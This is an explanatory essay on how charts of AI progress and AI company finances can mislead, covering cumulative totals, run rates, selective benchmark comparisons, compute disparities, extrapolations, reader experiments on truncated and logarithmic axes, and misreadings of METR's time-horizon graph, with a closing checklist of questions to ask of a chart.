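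In September 2013, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, showed a rising curve of cumulative iPhone sales with no numbers on the vertical axis. Quarterly iPhone sales had fallen from 47.8 million in the last quarter of 2012 to 37.4 million and then 31.2 million in the next two. Phone sales peak at Christmas, so much of that fall was seasonal. But a cumulative total can't go down, so the curve would have kept rising even if demand had collapsed.

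AI companies' cumulative figures include total downloads and total registered users, which count people who tried a product once and left. A running total can also hide a fall in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, so its running total went from $4.7 billion to $16.3 billion to about $33 billion. If revenue then halved in the fourth quarter, the total would still rise about 25%, to $42 billion, and the chart would show the drop only as a gentler slope.

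### Run rate beside annual revenue

A growing company's run-rate revenue is higher than its recent annual revenue, and the gap is wider the faster the company grows. Suppose a company's revenue grows by 10% every month. If its revenue was $100 million last year, it will be $314 million this year, and its run rate in the final month will be $502 million. A chart that puts last year's revenue next to this year's run rate shows fivefold growth, although annual revenue only tripled.

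In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's run rate was more than twice its revenue for the past year. A fair chart would compare either run rate or revenue with the same measure a year earlier.

A run rate also magnifies anything unusual in the month it is based on. Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13, so one extra $100 million order in that period raises the run rate by $1.3 billion. The $20 billion gap between the run rate that OpenAI reported to investors in October 2026 and the figure it had indicated earlier amounts to about $1.7 billion in monthly sales.

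### Choosing the rivals and the starting date

OpenAI's SWE-bench slide compared GPT-5 only with the company's own earlier models. GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 44.1 points and o3 by 5.8. It would have led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%, by 0.4 points.

Even that small lead is uncertain. The corrected chart came with a note that OpenAI had run 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and PC Gamer reports that some observers wondered whether the company had left out inconvenient ones. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477. Its score on the full test would be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. It would have to solve at least 16 of them to stay ahead of Claude.

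Even in careful work, the choice of models affects how growth looks. METR's chart of progress at Anthropic uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it without trend lines, with public models only, with Anthropic's Opus models only, and with only the largest model family of the time. These versions give different impressions of the same data. dprkay thinks the data fit a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, compared with 1.9 times in METR's main analysis. dprkay does not accuse METR of bad faith, but worries that trend lines push readers towards one interpretation when the data could be shown without them. The choice of starting date can also change the impression, as METR's doubling times for different periods showed.

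### More effort for the newer model

A launch chart can also compare a new model with an old one that used far less compute. The best-known case is the ARC-AGI chart for o3, on which o3's expensive setting used more than a thousand times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, the host, Rob Wiblin, sums up Ord's finding that the chart was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1, so the extra compute alone could account for the whole rise in the score. Ord adds that because o3 came out only months after o1, people took the result for a few months of progress. In his view it was closer to a preview of what ordinary budgets might buy a year or more later.

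Plotting the best scores by release date creates the same problem. Pencil Puzzle Bench is a collection of logic puzzles whose website lists the cost of each attempt. According to the blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, the leader in March 2026 was GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, which cost $8.08 per attempt. OpenAI's o3, one of the weakest models on the chart, cost $0.40, a twentieth as much. Spending doesn't explain all of the difference in scores, though, since Gemini 3 Pro did far better than o1 but cost only about 50% more ($1.27 versus $0.83).

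### Projections drawn like data

Charts often draw measurements and extrapolations as one line, and the extrapolated part usually climbs highest. Starting from a 40-hour time horizon, three more years of growth leads to about 1,400 hours (eight and a half working months) if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 20,500 hours (ten working years) if it doubles every four. Readers who see only one of these projections can't tell how much it depends on the chosen doubling time.

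Some forecasts are even more sensitive to their assumptions. METR notes that in a forecasting model from the group AI Futures, changing the one parameter that sets how quickly each doubling gets easier can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Projections can also be too low. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. METR measured a horizon of about a working week in the autumn of 2026, more than a year early. For everyday work, Naam's comparison with companies' internal figures suggests that the projections are too high.

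### Experiments on readers

Knowing about these devices gives people only limited protection. In Correll and colleagues' first experiment, 40 people saw bar and line charts with axes that started at 0, 25% or 50%, and rated on a five-point scale how large the differences were or how fast the values were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the ratings by 0.36 points on average, and starting it at 50% raised them further. The effect was just as large on line charts, where many design guides allow cut-off axes, as on bar charts.

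The second experiment, with 32 people, tested bars drawn to show that part of the scale was missing. Some had a visible break near the bottom and others faded out. Neither design reduced the ratings significantly. In the third, 25 people first had to type in the values of the first and last bars. They judged the size of the change equally well wherever the axis started, but they still rated the differences as larger when the axis was cut off.

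These were small groups rating abstract data. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found the same effect in 83.5% of participants across five studies, and it persisted after the researchers had taught people about cut-off axes. Skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly the effect influenced someone. PhD students in quantitative fields were also misled, and without a warning they were only slightly more resistant than those in the humanities. But later work by Winnifred Wijnker, summarised in Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), found that people misled by a graph do not necessarily stay misled.

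Logarithmic axes can mislead readers in a different way. In April 2020 Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the same curve of COVID-19 deaths, half on an ordinary axis and half on a logarithmic one, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. On the ordinary axis 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% on the logarithmic axis, which is worse than guessing. Deaths were still rising by more each week, but the logarithmic curve was flattening, and many people seem to have judged by its steepness. On a similar question about an invented disease, the regression results in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* imply that 92% of the ordinary-axis group answered correctly, compared with about 10% of the logarithmic-axis group. Both groups were about equally confident.

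Both groups also overestimated deaths a week ahead, by 17% with the ordinary axis and 31% with the logarithmic one. By contrast, *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that logarithmic axes improved predictions, so the result may depend on the chart. A commenter on Romano and colleagues' article noted that their logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000, where the recent figures lay.

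The effect of logarithmic scales on opinions is less certain than their effect on comprehension. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the logarithmic chart were less worried about the health crisis. But *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, a study of Canadians, found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement. Some readers distrust logarithmic scales. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 21 of 29 people, including health professionals, found one confusing or unfair, and one person complained that a 12% risk "has been manipulated to look higher!"

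Judging AI charts by their steepness can mislead in either direction. A logarithmic vertical axis makes a time horizon that keeps doubling look like steady addition, and a logarithmic horizontal axis makes a test score look like it takes fewer resources to raise than it does.

### Misreadings of METR's graph

METR publishes its uncertainty and its methods, but people still draw conclusions that its graph cannot support. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", in an article that METR recommended as "particularly nuanced". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the graph as evidence that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety cite it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The graph measures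 neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson concludes that AI will probably be more chaotic than sceptics believe and have less economic impact than most boosters predict.

People often mistakenly apply the horizon for software tasks to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 to 60 minutes on these tasks. The same note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

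Another mistake is to assume that a model with a 40-hour horizon can take over any task shorter than 40 hours. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Extrapolating from METR's typical ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 98% only on tasks of about 26 minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because METR says that estimating reliability at 99% would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains.

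### Exponential curves on tests that stop at 100%

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in a March 2026 essay that AI was improving exponentially. Besides METR's graph, he plotted scores on four tests with exponential curves through them, and wrote that most graphs of AI ability "have that same curve". *Large language models are not improving exponentially* replied that all four scores are percentages, and that an exponential curve would soon pass 100%.

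One of the four was GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts. Mollick's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would reach 100% after 237 × log2(100/87), or 48 days, in late April, and 110% about a month after that. The curve was also based on only five models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Mollick's curve lay above the scores of the eight most recent models. Mollick had written on X that he technically meant logistic improvement, but he left that out of the essay.

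The critic is right about the curves but makes the opposite mistake by reading the GPQA chart as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". GPQA scores rose from about 12% to about 94%, so they had to flatten as they neared 100%, whether or not the models kept improving. In the months that followed, METR's time horizon kept doubling about every four months and the Epoch Capabilities Index moved above its trend line, which fits steady or faster improvement.

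The post considers that GPQA's ceiling might be the cause, and turns to GDPval for a better test. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval, 12 points above GPT-5.2, the smallest gain between successive models on the chart. The post takes this as a sign of slowing. But the two models were released only about three months apart, and measuring the speed of progress requires dividing the gain by the time it took. The rise from 71% to 83% also cut the failure rate by 41%. Neither Mollick's four charts nor the reply to them can show whether ability was growing exponentially.

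### Questions to ask of a chart

- Does the vertical axis start at zero? If it doesn't and the chart uses bars, compare the printed numbers and ignore the heights.
- Does each step along an axis add the same amount or multiply by the same factor?
- Could the line have gone down? For a running total, work out what each period added.
- Is there a ceiling? Close to 100%, failure rates are more informative, and a harder test is better still.
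- Do the bars cover the same length of time, or is one a year's revenue and the next a month's sales times twelve?
- Did every model get the same tasks, the same number of attempts and a similar budget?
- Which missing rival or earlier starting date would make the growth look smallest?
- Where do the measurements stop, and how far apart are the plausible lines by the right-hand edge?
- Does the headline claim more than the unit allows? A time horizon measured on software tasks supports a claim about software tasks.
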